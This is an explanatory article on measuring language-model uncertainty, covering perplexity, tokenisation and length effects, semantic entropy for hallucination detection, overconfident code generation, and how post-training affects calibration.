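Computing perplexity needs no annotation, because the tokens of the text serve as the labels. But perplexity measures how well the model predicts the text, not whether the text is true, so a model can have a very low perplexity on a page of popular misconceptions.

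Developers first train a language model to minimise this NLL on a huge collection of text, producing a base model. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites strong evidence that base models are typically calibrated for the next token. On text like the training data, their average next-token entropy should therefore be close to their NLL per token, as it is for any calibrated classifier.

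### Length and tokenisation

NLL per token depends on how a model's tokeniser divides the text. Suppose two models score the same 1,000 characters:

| Model | Tokens | Total NLL (nats) | NLL per token | Perplexity | NLL per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 500 | 2.00 | 7.4 | 0.50 |
| B | 200 | 480 | 2.40 | 11.0 | 0.48 |

Model B gives the text a probability $e^{20}$ times higher, yet its perplexity is worse because its total negative log-likelihood, though smaller, is divided by far fewer tokens. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same tokeniser. For models with different tokenisers, dividing the total by the number of characters or bytes gives a fair comparison.

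Average next-token entropy has the same problem. If a model assigns probability 0.5 to each of two surnames and each surname is a single token, the entropy at that step is 0.693 nats. If each surname takes three tokens and the first token determines the other two, the entropies are 0.693, 0 and 0, and the average falls to 0.231 nats.

An answer's length affects its probability even when the tokeniser stays the same. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.90 and a 1,000-token answer 0.00004. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a method that multiplies the confidence scores of all the tokens in an answer. On long scientific answers, which averaged 2,403 tokens for the hardest dataset, the method gave scores near zero whether the answer was right or wrong.

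The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities over the tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, interpret this as assuming that uncertainty does not depend on length, and note that it has little theoretical justification. Averaging can also hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose a 20-token sentence contains a one-token name with a probability of 0.3 and 19 other tokens with probabilities of 0.999. The sentence's average NLL is 0.061 nats, while the name given alone as an answer would score 1.204 nats, even though the chance of a wrong name is the same in both cases.

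### Many wordings for one answer

The entropy over complete answers equals the expected sum of the next-token entropies along the way:

$$H(S \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i H(\text{next token} \mid s_{<i}, x)\right].$$

Entropy over output strings counts uncertainty about wording as well as content. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France ten times and gets "Paris" four times, "It is Paris" three times and "Lyon" three times. Treating each string as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.089 nats. But the first two strings mean the same thing, so the model gave one answer seven times and another three times, and the entropy over meanings is 0.611 nats. The other 0.478 nats come from the choice between two ways of saying "Paris".

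String entropy equals meaning entropy plus the average entropy of the wording given the meaning. Ten equally likely phrasings of "Paris" would have a string entropy of 2.303 nats and a meaning entropy of zero. A string-entropy threshold below 2.303 nats would flag that answer as uncertain, even though all ten phrasings name the same city.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a way to estimate the entropy over meanings, which they called semantic entropy. It takes three steps:

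1. Sample several answers to the same question from the same model.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second, smaller model judges whether each of two answers implies the other in the context of the question. If both implications hold, the answers go in the same group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

The second step needs fewer comparisons than it might seem, because a new answer has to match only one member of an existing group to join it. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of the groupings by hand and found the judgements about 93% accurate on one dataset and 96% on another.

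As written in the 2023 paper, the formula for the third step averages $-\ln P$ over the groups with equal weight, which would give 0.780 in the Paris example. Farquhar and colleagues later weighted each group by its probability instead, which gives the 0.611 above. When token probabilities are unavailable, they use each group's share of the samples as its probability.

An entropy estimate from ten samples is rough. An answer with a probability of 10% will be missing from all ten about 35% of the time, so a measured entropy of zero doesn't mean that the model gave other answers no probability.

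### How well semantic entropy predicts errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy could predict wrong answers, so AUROC here compares wrong answers with right ones rather than unfamiliar inputs with familiar ones. They sampled ten answers per question from OPT, an openly available model with 30 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 3.89 distinct answers to questions it got wrong and 1.89 to those it got right. Counting the distinct answers alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

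Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test with six models and five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and arithmetic word problems. They withheld the supporting passages to make the questions harder. For each question, they graded one answer sampled at a low temperature and computed the entropy from ten others sampled at a temperature of 1. The AUROCs, averaged over the 30 combinations, were:

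| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings, adjusted for length | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

The gap between the first and third rows comes largely from grouping answers by meaning. At an AUROC of 0.79, about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer is still ranked in the wrong order, and some of those errors come from the grouping. When asked when a television service launched, one model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

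To test longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims. They had a model write questions that each claim might answer, then measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. The method again detected false claims better than asking the model directly. All of these models are now several generations old.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast between token entropy and semantic entropy. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of zero, although the right answer was B. Five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.332 nats.

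These two numbers can't describe the same distribution. The paper reports answers of two to five tokens, with each token's probability above 0.999, and five answers sampled with those probabilities would all agree at least 97% of the time. The paper's samples presumably came from a higher temperature or a different prompt. The varied answers may still be a useful warning, but the example compares two sampling procedures as well as two kinds of entropy.

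### The same wrong answer every time

Semantic entropy detects answers that change from sample to sample. If a model learned a misconception and repeats it every time, the entropy is zero, just as an ensemble shows no disagreement when its members share a confident error. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which five samples all express the same wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their claims, and Farquhar said in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement that the method won't catch consistent mistakes.

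*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy is a weak predictor of wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. Classifiers trained on the model's internal state reached AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.92.

However, those classifiers needed labelled examples of right and wrong answers, and Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar classifier did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than its training questions. TruthfulQA is also close to a worst case, since its questions target confident errors. An operator cannot tell from either result what share of a model's mistakes on ordinary questions are consistent.

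### Failing programs with low entropy

Code is a stricter test, because a single confident mistake can make a whole program fail. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested four open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It ran each generated program against a test suite and compared the outcome with 17 uncertainty scores from the generation. On two benchmarks of short Python tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the best score for each combination of model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696, but no score was consistently the best. The AUROC for entropy ranged from 0.524 to 0.639.

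Looking only at the least certain parts of a program didn't help much either, because the entropies of failing and passing programs still overlapped heavily. One failing program, for example, compared only neighbouring elements in a list when the task was to compare all pairs. Its average token probability was about the same as that of a correct program. Each line was plausible code, and the error lay in what the lines did together.

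Rathnasuriya and Yang also kept only the 10% of programs with the highest average token probability:

| Model and benchmark | Pass rate, all programs | Pass rate, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, MBPP+ | 46.0% | 65.8% |
| OpenCoder, MBPP+ | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 6.5% | 0% |
| QwenCoder, BigCodeBench | 8.2% | 0% |

BigCodeBench has 1,140 harder tasks that use many software libraries. On this benchmark, choosing programs by confidence did worse than choosing them at random. A random tenth of the programs would have included about seven passing ones for CodeLlama and nine for QwenCoder, but the most confident tenth included none, including when programs were ranked by entropy.

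Recalibration made the probabilities more accurate on average but did not separate programs that passed from those that failed. For CodeLlama on MBPP+, it lowered the Brier score (the two-outcome version, which runs from 0 to 1) from 0.459 to 0.248. Predicting the 46% pass rate for every program would have scored about the same.

For models of the size studied, low entropy is a poor reason to skip the tests, but the study leaves open whether larger models behave the same way. It also didn't test semantic entropy, which for code might mean grouping programs by what they do when run.

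### Calibration after post-training

After a model's initial training, developers usually post-train it to follow instructions, satisfy users or solve problems. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises evidence that post-training damages calibration even when accuracy improves. It also notes that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that abstains.

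The effect of rewarding correct answers follows from the earlier discussion of scoring rules. Suppose that, given what a model knows, answer $k$ has a probability $p_k$ of being right, and the model gives that answer with probability $q_k$. If it earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is

$$\sum_k p_k\, q_k.$$

This is the linear score, which is not a proper scoring rule because it rewards overconfidence. If two possible answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a model that samples them at those rates scores 0.52 on average, while one that always gives the first answer scores 0.60. Training on this reward alone pushes the entropy towards zero, though developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

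Nakkiran and colleagues explain why base models should do better. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning for each question in a group, but that meaning is right for only 60% of the questions. Lowering the probability of every wording of that meaning would improve the model's NLL by about 0.023 nats per question. Training on NLL should already have made such an easy improvement, as long as the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration over meanings is equivalent to having no improvement of this kind left, but their claim that training makes all such improvements is partly conjecture.

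They tested the idea in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers per question. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated over meanings, whatever their size. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, a model further trained with NLL on example answers was still fairly well calibrated, but a version then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was badly miscalibrated.

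Writing out reasoning first also made base models miscalibrated, but in the opposite direction: they became underconfident. On school arithmetic, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples than calibration would require. The theory requires that the model be able to predict its final answer before working through the problem, and it couldn't.

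Müller and colleagues studied the same question with 685,000 responses from up to 20 models. When they asked for a single letter in multiple-choice tests, many instruction-tuned models put almost all their probability on one option for nearly every question. Temperature scaling can't fix this if the remaining differences in probability no longer track correctness. Results for models trained to reason at length varied by developer. gpt-oss and Magistral also concentrated their probability on one option, while the probabilities of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 stayed spread out and were often at least as well calibrated as those of their base models.

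Their results for complete answers are harder to reconcile with those of Nakkiran and colleagues. Müller and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing on an answer was well calibrated, even though every model in that test was post-trained and wrote out its reasoning. They present this as an extension of the earlier result, but Nakkiran and colleagues' theory doesn't predict calibration under those conditions, and their experiments often found none. The difference in methods may matter. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked about each option separately, while Nakkiran and colleagues let the models answer freely. Both sets of results suggest that agreement between samples is informative, but an operator who wants to read 70% agreement as a 70% chance of being right should first check calibration on similar questions.

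Lower entropy after post-training doesn't always make it a worse detector. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared two code models before and after instruction tuning:

| Model | AUROC of entropy before | AUROC of entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder | 0.492 | 0.524 |
| DeepSeekCoder | 0.442 | 0.567 |

After tuning, OpenCoder's and DeepSeekCoder's predictions both became more certain on their failing programs. OpenCoder's average entropy on those programs fell by about half, from 0.475 to 0.240, but the change in AUROC was within the margin of error. Before tuning, DeepSeekCoder's entropy tended to be slightly lower for failing programs than for passing ones, and this reversed slightly after tuning.

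Post-training can also lower entropy on prompts with no single correct answer. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tested open-ended prompts such as "Think of a food" and found that the post-trained model concentrated on far fewer choices than its base model. Low entropy on such a prompt reflects a learned preference for certain answers rather than knowledge.

Developers could instead train models to be calibrated. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes an extra reward for right answers that agree with the model's other samples and for wrong answers that disagree with them. The paper reports that after this training, semantic entropy was better calibrated and better at detecting errors. This seems more direct than rescaling the probabilities afterwards, since it changes which answers the model repeats.

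### Prompts unlike the training data

The categories that work for image classifiers fit language models poorly. A cat-and-dog classifier has no label for an airplane, but a language model can write any string, so it can always express the right answer to a new question, and that answer's NLL is normally finite. It is harder to decide which prompts count as out-of-distribution, because that requires comparing them with the training data. For a large model, that data may include much of the public internet, so a question that seems obscure may have appeared in it many times. Many developers also don't disclose their training data.

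Researchers can instead write prompts that are unlikely to have appeared anywhere. *Absurd World* (2026) tested OpenAI and Google models on problems set in worlds with altered rules. Performance was lower where average entropy was higher, and wrong answers often had higher entropy than right ones. These results are encouraging, but each data point averages all of one model's answers under one set of rules, so they don't show how well entropy would identify individual errors. The prompts also use ordinary words and sentences, so only their rules are unfamiliar.

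Even the theory of calibration over meanings depends on how the test questions relate to the training data, which is unknown. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that each set of test questions forms a reasonably large part of the training distribution, which they consider plausible for standard benchmarks. The assumption is much less plausible for questions about a company's internal documents or events after the training data ended.

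A more practical reference point is the set of questions an operator used to choose an entropy threshold. The operator knows exactly what that set contains and can check whether new questions differ from it in topic, language or length. This check doesn't show whether the threshold still works on the new questions, so the operator also has to grade a sample of the new answers.
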